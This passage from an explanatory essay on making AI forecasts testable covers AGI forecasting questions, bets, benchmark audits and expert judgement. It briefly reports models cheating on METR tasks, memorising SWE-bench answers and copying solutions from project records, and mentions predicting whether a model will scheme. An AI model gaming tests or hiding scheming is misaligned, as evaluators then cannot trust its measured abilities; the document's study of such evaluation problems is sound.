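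This suggests that the funder shouldn't be satisfied just because the laboratory has filled in the "refuting result" box. In the benchmark, requiring this field made proposals easier to check but didn't make them better. The evidence on quality is limited, partly because nobody ran the proposed experiments. Three computer science undergraduates who judged a sample also agreed only modestly with one another, though their clear majorities matched the AI judge in 34 of 39 cases.

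Software can also screen predictions for vagueness. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific events into forecasting questions and had an AI critic review them. The critic checked that each question matched its source, had an objectively verifiable answer and didn't give that answer away. It also removed under-specified yes-or-no questions. In a human check based on 200 events, the critic's precision was 93.7% for yes-or-no questions and 85.8% for multiple-choice ones. Precision covers only the questions the critic kept, so it doesn't measure how many good ones the critic rejected.

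In a simpler version of this screen, an assessor gives a language model her draft and asks it to describe a result that two fair judges would disagree about. For the laboratory's prediction, it might describe a machine that produces an excellent report after the professional's deadline. If the draft has no time limit, she should add one. She has to check the suggestions herself, and a model that finds no loophole may have missed one.

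### How unstated conditions change the answer

A prediction that doesn't specify the harness can be both true and false of the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

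Suppose someone had predicted that an AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026. She could cite the second score and her opponent the first, and both would be reporting the results accurately. The standard harness is better for comparing models, because it doesn't depend on who made them. The other harness is more relevant to a claim about the most a model can achieve with its maker's tools. A forecaster has to say beforehand which harness her prediction is about.

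How a test counts cheating can matter even more. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the estimates robust.

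Khoja's threshold of eight hours is below all three figures, so the verdict would be the same whichever one was used. A prediction of 40 hours would fail on one figure and succeed on the other two. A forecaster can avoid this by stating in the criteria how cheating is counted, for instance that an attempt fails if the model gets the answer by a method the task forbids. If she doesn't know how the evaluator will treat cheating, she can choose a threshold far enough from the expected result that it won't matter.

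### How real questions define general AI

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, runs two well-known questions about general AI. An early version of the easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required one unified system to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell chatbots from people;
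- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd problems, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, using less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus now calls such a system "weakly general AI". In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick said that AI had met three of the four criteria, all but the game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd problems and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the criteria require a single model to do them all. The limit on SAT papers also works less well now, because a model trained on much of the public web has probably seen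 more than ten, and outsiders can't easily check.

The Turing test criterion shows the value of careful wording. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this criterion was the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which somebody tries to make the system fail. Metaculus also ran a question that depended on the prize itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), and resolved it as "Ambiguous" about a month after it opened. The question about weakly general AI requires only that a system pass a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so it can still be resolved after the contest ends, but somebody has to decide which tests are similar enough.

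As a fallback, the early text sent such disputes to a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he chose. It also allowed a confident, credible statement from a system's developers to settle the question without a demonstration. That saves money, but it lets developers supply the evidence when they have a stake in the result.

The harder question concerns the "first general AI system". The version that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserved in March 2026 requires a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to identify the machine. The system must also be able to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects, and meet a programming criterion. Earlier wording also required at least 75% in every subject, but the March text doesn't. Removing that minimum substantially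 weakens the question as a test of generality, because a system facing 50 subjects could score zero in four of them and still average 90% by getting about 98% in the rest.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the harder question, later called it out of date and proposed a single test to replace it. A machine and several people each talk to judges for at least two hours. The judges and human participants must all have an expert understanding of AI and how it fails, and they all try to make the machine lose. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the people. With five human participants, for example, at least half the judges must mistake a person for the machine.

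These rules remove much of the vagueness in "Turing test", but the definition of a pass is more lenient than it sounds. The machine passes even if half the judges identify it correctly. The rules also set no minimum number of judges. If each judge has a 20% chance of mistaking a person for the machine, the machine would pass about 3% of the time with ten judges, but 36% of the time with two, when one mistake is enough. The main protection against such a small trial is a clause that lets Metaculus's administrators reject badly designed tests.

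*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, relies more openly on judges. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent sceptic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In December 2024 they listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses.

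Ordinary adults can do, or come close to doing, four of the tasks: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and mastering the basics of a new video game. Two need professional skill: writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can verify.

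The terms include several conditions that forecasters often omit. Ten completely separate systems don't qualify, although some tailoring is allowed. Each task may use about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The judges decide whether a task is feasible, so AI can get credit for a task even if nobody has built a system to do it. Marcus and Brundage also narrowed the mathematics task after an expert raised concerns. It now requires success on all of 20 papers that use only results already in formal libraries, or within a limited amount of extra reading.

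Readers still found gaps in the bet's terms. One commenter objected that a single lucky legal brief might count, because the terms didn't specify how often a system had to succeed. Another noted that 10,000 lines of code can mean very different amounts of work in different programming languages. The bettors gave their judges broad discretion to deal with such cases.

The judges will probably need it. If AI did every task except the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, it would complete seven, one short of the target. Brundage can therefore win only if the panel finds that AI has reached a Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel standard in at least one of those three. The bet runs until the end of 2027, so it has no winner yet.

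The Forecasting Research Institute goes further and makes the judgement itself the criterion. Its question resolves according to whether most members of its panel of experts and practised forecasters agree that AGI exists. The panel applies a definition that, as Lee summarises it, requires the AI to surpass professionals in the top tenth of their field at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. But no fixed test shows when an AI has met this definition.

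A panel can consider evidence that nobody foresaw, and its criterion won't go out of date the way a limit on SAT papers does. But its members are partly forecasting their own future opinions, and they may all make the same mistake. One trader declined to bet on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because the result depended on the agreement of "industry experts", whom he considered biased.

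| Question | Who decides | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | A demonstration or the developer's statement, with a vote of three in a dispute | 3 September 2027 (Metaculus, October 2026) |
| First general AI system | Demonstrations, with administrators checking the Turing test | 8 November 2030 (Metaculus, October 2026) |
| Barnett's Turing test | The test's judges, with administrators checking the design | 10 May 2029 (Metaculus, late 2025) |
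| Marcus–Brundage bet | A panel that both sides accept | 83% for Marcus (Metaculus, January 2025) |
| AGI according to the panel | A majority of its members | 2050 (Lee, on a spring 2026 survey) |

The dates are medians, and the first and last are about 23 years apart, though both could be reported as forecasts of AGI. Different people made them, so the definitions don't explain the whole gap, but a date quoted without its criteria loses much of its meaning. The forecasts also become outdated. In the March copy that Longterm Wiki preserved, the median for the first general AI system was September 2032, nearly two years later than the October median.

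### When the bettors disagree about the result

Even a narrow bet can end in an argument. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, with ten attempts at each. One scene was a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Three months later he claimed to have won with pictures from Google's Imagen. But Imagen would not draw people at the time, so the prompts had asked for robots instead. Many readers also thought the pictures got details wrong, and he withdrew the claim. In 2025 he again claimed to have won, this time with pictures from a newer OpenAI model.

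The bet specified a task, a threshold, a number of attempts and a date. The trouble came from a substitution in the prompts and from a winner who announced his own victory. A rule against changing the prompts would have prevented the first problem. To avoid the second, someone outside the bet could have judged the pictures before either side announced a result.

Published numbers leave less room for this kind of dispute. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one person staked $5,000 against another's $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026. Early that year a reader concluded that Anthropic's revenue had easily passed the bet's target, even on cautious estimates. The bettor who expected no crash agreed and asked for payment. A bet on published numbers still needs a rule about whether it can end early.

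### Does a precise test miss the point of "general"?

Many researchers would object to this exercise. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that success on a fixed set of tasks doesn't establish this. In their view, people who define AGI by benchmark scores have replaced the original idea with an easier one.

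Passing a list of tasks can't prove that an AI system is general, because any list is finite and developers can train for the tasks on it. But a list that doesn't define generality can provide strong evidence of it, provided that a system without general ability would probably fail. Marcus accepted a list of ten tasks for his bet and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality.

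A prediction that a system will pass several tests is more likely to fail if the system is narrow than a prediction that it will pass one. Suppose a general system passes each of four tests with probability 0.95 and a narrow one passes each with probability 0.5. The general system is then 1.9 times as likely as the narrow one to pass a single test, and about 13 times as likely to pass all four if the results are independent. But if the narrow system's developer has trained it for tests of this kind, it may pass all four half the time, and the general system is then less than twice as likely to do so. Four similar tests therefore provide little more evidence than one. The tests should demand different abilities, and some of the tasks should be new.

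The scoring rule can also require breadth. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a score that averages ten equally weighted categories of mental ability. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. A system that scores 50% or less in any category can't average more than 95%, even if it is perfect in the other nine. This stops a system from passing with a large gap in its abilities, but it doesn't answer the complaint about fixed tests.

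Another reply is to let a panel decide whatever the criteria leave open. This works best when the criteria list the cases in which the panel may step in, such as when the test has leaked or the system used a forbidden tool. If the panel can overrule any result it dislikes, the test is only advisory. The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* went to this extreme by promising to decide according to whether he felt comfortable calling the winning system AGI, which nobody else can check.

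Some psychologists doubt that general intelligence exists. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, says there is no such thing, artificial or natural, because different problems need different abilities that can conflict with one another. If she is right, better-worded criteria won't identify a true threshold for AGI, but people can still predict which jobs a machine will do, at what cost and by when.

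The funder and the laboratory can therefore ask for two separate verdicts. The machine's results on the 100 jobs determine whether the prediction came true. Afterwards, a panel can say whether the machine deserves to be called general, and why. If the machine does 85 of the jobs and the panel still says no, the laboratory's prediction was correct, and the funder can use the panel's reasons to list the abilities that the next test should include.

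## Choosing an objective test and checking that it measures the claim

Testing the laboratory's prediction about 100 office jobs requires professionals to write those jobs from scratch. Most people who make a claim about an AI system name an existing benchmark instead. This is often sensible, because a well-known benchmark comes with a scorer, a record of earlier results and people who have looked for its faults. But its designers had their own purpose, so an assessor has to check whether a score on it is evidence for the claim.

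### Why researchers began to share tests

Document retrieval researchers had used shared tests since the 1960s, but speech and translation researchers began doing so only after losing their funders' trust.

John Pierce, an engineer and research executive at Bell Labs, did much to reduce funding for machine translation and speech recognition. In 1966 a committee he chaired told the US government that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. Three years later he published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?", in which he complained that speech researchers spent a lot of money without gaining any solid knowledge. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, funded some speech work until the mid-1970s and then stopped for about ten years.

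*A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes how language researchers won grants in the boom years of AI. At the end of each grant, they declared the problems in their last proposal solved and promised something more ambitious in the next. When Church worked on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on in the late 1980s, people told him that this and every other problem in syntax had been solved. But he found that his colleagues were pleased to see a method that actually worked.

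Charles Wayne of DARPA restarted the funding in the mid-1980s by building a programme around evaluation. Church and Hestness think no other kind of programme could have got funding in America at the time. At the 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the linguist Mark Liberman dated the start to 1987 and said the idea began as insurance against fraud.

### How the common task method works

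Researchers call Wayne's approach the common task method. In speech recognition it works like this:

1. The organisers choose a task and a score. For transcribing speech, the usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.
2. They give every team the same training data, which consists of recordings with correct transcripts.
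3. They record other speech for the test and withhold it.
4. Each team runs its system on the test recordings and sends the output, in a fixed format, to an outside body. For the DARPA programmes this was NIST, the US government's measurement institute.
5. The outside body scores all the output with one program, and the teams meet to compare results and methods. They repeat the exercise with new and usually harder recordings.

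These steps stop teams from blaming their training data, memorising the answers or choosing a flattering metric after seeing the results. *Authors vs. Speakers*, a post on the blog Language Log, points out that people in speech and language technology now take this arrangement for granted, and recommends Pierce's letter to those too young to remember anything else.

Liberman thinks that, besides preventing fraud, the method was an extremely good way for researchers to share technical ideas and explore many possible solutions. He suggests that its main benefits may have been making the field easier to enter and speeding up communication. A newcomer with a good idea no longer needed a famous laboratory, since she could take the public data and post a score.

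It is harder to say how much of the technical progress the common task method caused. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) summarises a history of the field by Liberman and Wayne. The summary credits the method, but also several years of generous funding, much larger collections of data and rapidly growing computing power. These all arrived together, and nobody ran a parallel programme without the shared tests for comparison.

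### What a single score leaves out

Some of the earliest criticism came from people inside the programme. In 1992 Price, Hirschman and colleagues, in *Subject-Based Evaluation Measures for Interactive Spoken Language Systems*, examined how DARPA scored systems that answered spoken questions about flights. The score was

weighted error = share of questions unanswered + 2 × share answered wrongly

so a wrong answer cost twice as much as no answer. A developer who wants a low weighted error should therefore make the system answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever a traveller would prefer.

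Price and colleagues gave examples of what the test rewarded and penalised. Suppose a traveller asks for flights to Boston that arrive before 7 a.m. A system that lists such flights from every city in the country would typically get credit for a correct answer. A system that asks where the traveller is leaving from would get no score, because the test used recorded conversations and nobody was there to reply. Another traveller asks for flights from Boston to Dallas on a wide-body aircraft. If the system says that it missed the last part and shows all the flights to Dallas, the scorer could count that as wrong.

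They proposed having twelve volunteers each solve two travel problems, one on each of two systems, while the researchers recorded how satisfied they were, how fast they worked and whether they got the right answer. The researchers could then check whether the official scores rose and fell with what users cared about. They wrote that "we need to evaluate our evaluation measures". They had planned to compare three systems at two laboratories, but problems with software licences and incompatible hardware reduced this to two systems at one laboratory.

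Nine years later, the Cambridge computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones made the general case. In *Automatic language and information processing* (2001), she examined six kinds of task that DARPA had evaluated and argued that the tests left out the setting in which people use a system. She advised, "Don't look at the system, look at its role".

Speech recognition shows what she meant. Suppose a caller says "show me flights to Boston on Sunday". One system transcribes this as "show me a flight to Boston Sunday", which keeps the meaning but makes three errors on a seven-word request, a word error rate of 43%. Another writes "show me flights to Austin on Sunday", which has an error rate of only 14% but gets the destination wrong. Word error rate is a good measure of transcription, but few people want a transcript for its own sake. Sparck Jones points out that a program that searches recordings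 ignores small words like "a" and "on", and that once the transcripts are fairly good, the search method affects the results far more than further improvements in transcription do.

She thought controlled tests were useful for developing the basic technology and did not want to abolish them. She also observed that tasks differ in how much a test can measure without considering users. A spoken sentence has more or less one correct transcript, but the right summary of an article depends on the reader, because one that suits an investor may be useless to an engineer. Anyone making a claim about summaries therefore has to specify who will read them.

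Church and Hestness report that the problem persisted. Jack Godfrey, who worked on speech evaluation, noticed a large gap between systems' performance in academic contests and their performance on sponsors' own problems. Sponsors can reduce this gap by supplying some of the test material themselves.

### Five checks on a test

Before relying on a test, an assessor can check five things:

- **Validity:** Do systems that score well also do well at what the claim is about?
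- **Answer keys:** Does the scorer accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one?
- **Leakage:** Could the system have seen the questions or answers during training?
- **Room at the top:** Can a better system still get a better score?
- **Number of items:** Are there enough questions to tell a real difference from luck?

Price and colleagues' plan was a check on validity. An easier check is to give the test to a system that should fail it. If a program that can't see the pictures does well on a test of visual reasoning, the questions must contain clues to the answers. The result also gives the assessor a rough estimate of how often a false claim would pass, which she needs for the likelihood ratio.

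Answer keys can exclude reasonable answers even to simple questions. Church and Hestness describe a set of labelled photographs whose key allows only one label for each marked region. A system might reasonably label one region "baseball cap", "cap", "green hat", "hat" or "head", but the scorer will reject four of the five. Systems matched the key about half the time, and Church and Hestness believe the systems' real performance was better. They recommend sending disagreements between the system and the key to human judges after the test. The judges shouldn't know which answer came from the key, or they may defer to it.

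### What happened when engineers audited the coding tests

The most detailed recent evidence about faulty tests comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks, each based on a fault reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and must fix the fault. The verdict is objective because it depends only on whether the repaired code passes a set of tests that the model is not shown. Some of these tests check the repair, and others check that nothing else has broken.

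OpenAI created this version in 2024 because the original benchmark had many bad tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Many developers then reported their scores on these 500 problems when they released a model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they found.

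They judged that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that gave the function another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the task hadn't asked for. One task described a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

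The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose tasks that a good model often failed. For the same reason, they mostly found tests that reject correct work. An auditor should also sample tasks that models pass, because tests that accept bad work would show up there.

The audit also found leakage. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of the task and the exact repair. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 also reproduced a repair. These answers show that all three models had been trained on some of the material, but they don't show how much this raised their scores.

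GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. Passing such a task is better evidence of memory than of programming skill.

The faults also lowered the highest score a model could fairly reach. About 82 of the 138 audited tasks were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no model could pass any of those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score without it would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so a reader who saw progress slowing might have blamed the models when the benchmark had few fair tasks left unsolved.

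OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

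OpenAI has an interest in these findings, since it sells some of the models that the faulty tests marked down. But its first audit also revealed leaked knowledge in its own model, and an outsider found similar faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Both audits of the benchmark found a serious problem, but their estimates of its size differ.

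For both benchmarks, only the scoring is objective. Experts chose the tasks, wrote the answers and decided what the tests should check, and other experts later decided which tasks were unfair. An assessor who cites a benchmark score relies on all these judgements, so she should ask who has checked the benchmark since models became good at it. A strong model's failures help reviewers find mistakes in a benchmark, but the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified in 2024 had no such failures to examine.

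### How many items a comparison needs

Suppose that one model solves 70% of a 500-task benchmark and another solves 75%. The tasks are a sample of all the tasks that somebody might have chosen, and a different 500 would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures how much the gap between the two scores would typically vary by chance:

standard error of the gap = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.028

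The gap of 0.05 is therefore about 1.8 standard errors. The conventional threshold is 1.96, which two equally good models would reach by chance only 5% of the time. With the same two scores, the benchmark would need about 610 tasks for the gap to reach that threshold.

Even 610 tasks are too few for someone planning a test. If one model really is five points better, the measured gap will vary around five points, so a test with 610 tasks would detect the difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about 1,250 tasks.

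This calculation treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of tasks. Usually both models attempt the same tasks, so only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails affect the comparison. Suppose the higher-scoring model solves 50 tasks that the other fails, and fails 25 that the other solves. The gap is still 25 tasks out of 500, but the standard error is the square root of 75, or about 8.7 tasks, so the gap is 2.9 standard errors. Readers can make this much more sensitive comparison when developers publish the result for every task, not just the total.

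Church and Hestness observe that leaderboards rarely show error bars. Even when they do, the bars may be too short. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from 12 projects, and a model that knows one project well will probably do well on all of that project's tasks, so the benchmark provides less evidence than 500 independent tasks would. Adding items makes a score more precise but doesn't correct errors caused by a bad answer key.

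The funder from the earlier example can apply all five checks to the laboratory's memory module, which has to answer 90% of a hidden set of factual questions about 1,000 documents.

| Check | What the funder does | What would worry her |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Asks the module the questions before it has read the documents | It gets 60%, so many answers are easy to guess |
| Answer keys | Has two people answer 100 questions with the documents open | They agree with each other and not with the key |
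| Leakage | Keeps the questions on her own computers and uses new documents | The laboratory wrote some of the documents |
| Room at the top | Runs an ordinary search program on the same questions | It gets 97%, so 90% would be no achievement |
| Number of items | Writes 500 questions | A score near 90% is uncertain by about 2.6 points either way |

The answer keys deserve most of her attention. If 6% of them are wrong, a module that answers 95% of the questions correctly will score only about 89% and fail.

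### Testing a task and testing an ability

A module can pass all these checks and still show nothing about general intelligence. Hernández-Orallo explains why by distinguishing what a system does from what it can do or learn to do. A task-oriented test measures results on a defined class of problems, while an ability-oriented test uses results on some problems as evidence of an ability that should also help with others.

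For a task-oriented test, he defines average performance as

performance = the sum, over all problems, of (weight of the problem × expected result on it)

The weights represent how often each problem comes up, or how much it matters. For a specialised system, people can often agree on them. A speech recogniser for a call centre, for example, should do well on the calls the centre actually gets. For a general system, nobody knows the weights, and whoever chooses them can change the result. Hernández-Orallo warns that when researchers choose the problems on which their own method is tested, the result may be closer to the method's best performance than to its average.

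A claim of generality has to name a range of problems. The range can be wide, but it can't be "all possible problems", because the no-free-lunch theorems show that, under certain assumptions, every method does equally well when averaged over all of them. Hernández-Orallo argues that this doesn't make AI research futile, as some people have concluded, because the assumptions don't fit the real world. Some real problems are far more likely than others, so one method can be better than another on average.

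He also argues that a task-oriented test partly measures the designers. On his account, the team behind Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer. The designers had worked out beforehand much of what the machine needed to know. Their preparation doesn't matter to someone who only wants good chess, but it matters a great deal for a claim of generality, which usually means that a machine can cope with problems its designers never thought of. Testing that claim requires problems the designers couldn't have prepared for.

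Hernández-Orallo considers several ways to build such tests. One is to adapt the tests that psychologists use on people and animals. Their questions are good indicators of an ability in humans, whose mental skills tend to be correlated, but may not be in machines. Another way is to generate problems from the mathematics of computation, so that the tester knows exactly how difficult each one is and never runs out of new ones.

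The funder could try something similar on a small scale. She asked what the machine would do that others could not, and one possible answer was that it would learn an unfamiliar board game from ten examples. She could write a program that invents board games, use it to generate 300 games once the machine is final, and measure how well the machine plays each one after ten examples. She should look at its worst results as well as its average, because a machine that learns 200 games perfectly and the other 100 not at all can learn only a certain type of game.

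The result would still apply only to the kind of board game that her program invents. If she repeated the exercise with unfamiliar file formats and office procedures, and the same machine learned all three quickly, a general ability to learn would explain the results much better than three separate talents would. The score would also depend on the software around the machine, as it did on ARC-AGI-3, so she should keep that software the same throughout.

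### Ng's test, in which a judge invents the job

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which combines a test of ability with human judgement. The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal the plan in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

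Ng objects to ordinary benchmarks mainly because their questions are fixed beforehand. Developers end up tuning their models to those questions, at least indirectly, and any fixed set covers only a narrow part of intelligence. A judge who can invent any job avoids both problems. Ng also prefers testing work to testing conversation. He says programs in the Loebner Prize had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, which has little to do with intelligence or usefulness.

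The training period is the best part of Ng's design because the candidate has to learn an unfamiliar job and respond to correction, which general intelligence ought to help with. Most benchmarks test what a system can already do.

But a fairly narrow machine might happen to be good at one job. As with the lists of tests for AGI, passing in several different jobs would be much stronger evidence than passing in one. Ng doesn't specify how many jobs or judges a candidate should face.

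Another difficulty is that the result depends on which job the judge chooses. One judge might choose a job full of routine paperwork and another a job that depends on calming angry customers, and a machine could pass the first test and fail the second. Results from different years would be hard to compare, because the jobs would be different. Ng says it would be a good thing if every system failed, since that would reduce the hype about AGI. A judge who agrees could make failure more likely by choosing a harder job, and a judge who works for an AI company could choose an easy one. Giving the same job to a skilled person offers some protection, because the judge can't set an impossible task, but she could still choose one that suits people better than machines.

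Organisers could fix much of this while keeping the jobs a surprise. Many judges could each write a job and seal it, and the organisers could draw five at random for each candidate. Other professionals could then grade the work without knowing whether it came from a person or a machine. OpenAI moved partly towards this approach after its first audit, when it praised GDPval, a benchmark in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results as a whole. OpenAI admits that this takes a lot of resources.

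Ng's test is too expensive for a funder to run every month. During the project, she could use cheap automatic tests to rule out machines that are clearly not ready, and save the sealed jobs for a machine that passes those tests. She would also want two groups of professionals to grade some of the same work separately. If the groups often disagree, the machine's result will depend heavily on which group grades it.

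## Using expert judgement and knowing when to trust it

If two groups of professionals grade the same work alike, the funder knows that their grading is consistent, but both groups could be making the same mistake, as the physicists who believed in the aether did. Judging a machine that nobody has built is harder, because the experts have no work to grade. But even before she hears their opinions, the funder can learn a lot about how far to trust them from the kind of question she is asking.

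### When experience produces skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) compares two research traditions that seemed to contradict each other. Gary Klein had studied commanders of firefighting companies. They usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. They had learned from years of fighting fires to recognise what was about to happen.

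Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching and interviewing each one, he felt sure he could tell how the candidate would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

The two psychologists expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that an intuitive judgement deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler suggest that the second condition depends on the first, because people learn from immediate, accurate feedback, and experience can supply accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

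In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. Some had studied experts on behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and others experts in static subjects such as physics, so they reached different conclusions about experts in general. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, drew on this work to list the features of tasks that experts do well. In these tasks, the problems are fairly predictable and recur, feedback is available, and experts can analyse the problem objectively and split it into parts. Experts do badly on unique problems that give no feedback and allow only subjective analysis.

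The three claims from the beginning fit these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | The speech recogniser will make under 5% errors | The next model will not scheme | The twelve-module machine will reach human-level intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cases | Many earlier recognisers | A few earlier models, which may differ in the ways that matter | No finished machine |
| Feedback | A score after every test | Patchy, since a successful schemer leaves no sign | None for years |
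| Objective analysis | Word error rate | Available for some of the abilities scheming needs | None agreed |
| Separate parts | Noise, accents and vocabulary | Ability, motive and opportunity | Twelve modules, but not their combined effect |

An engineer who has built ten speech recognisers is probably worth listening to about the eleventh. Her experience gives her much less advantage over other well-read people on the architecture claim. The funder therefore has to ask who is an expert on each claim, and some claims may have no experts.

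The conditions for developing intuition can also improve. The common task method gave speech researchers regular scores on new recordings, providing the feedback they needed to develop their intuition. Experts can get similar feedback by splitting a problem up and practising on the parts that produce results.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which is progress through hard work and money, from insight, which needs a new idea. People can often estimate how long grind will take, at least on projects they aren't involved in. Hardly anyone can predict when an insight will arrive, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when a famous problem will be solved. Finishing the laboratory's memory module looks like grind. Getting twelve modules to form a mind may need an insight, and if it does, the laboratory's record of delivering modules on time is little help in predicting it.

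### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to be poor at predicting when human-level AI would arrive, and they tested this. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He and Sotala then compared the 62 made by experts with the 33 made by non-experts.

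Expert and non-expert predictions looked almost the same. About 34% of the expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the non-expert ones. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing to the prediction of dates.

Four years later Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that eight columns recorded how each person had reached a prediction, and one of them was headed "expert authority". A mark there seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained opinion, whether the predictor's own or somebody else's. The column had marks for 62 predictions and none for the other 33, exactly the sizes of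 the two groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

So an AI researcher who gave reasons for a date had counted as a non-expert, and a non-expert who cited researchers had counted as an expert. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

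| Predictors | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everybody else | 13% | 50% |

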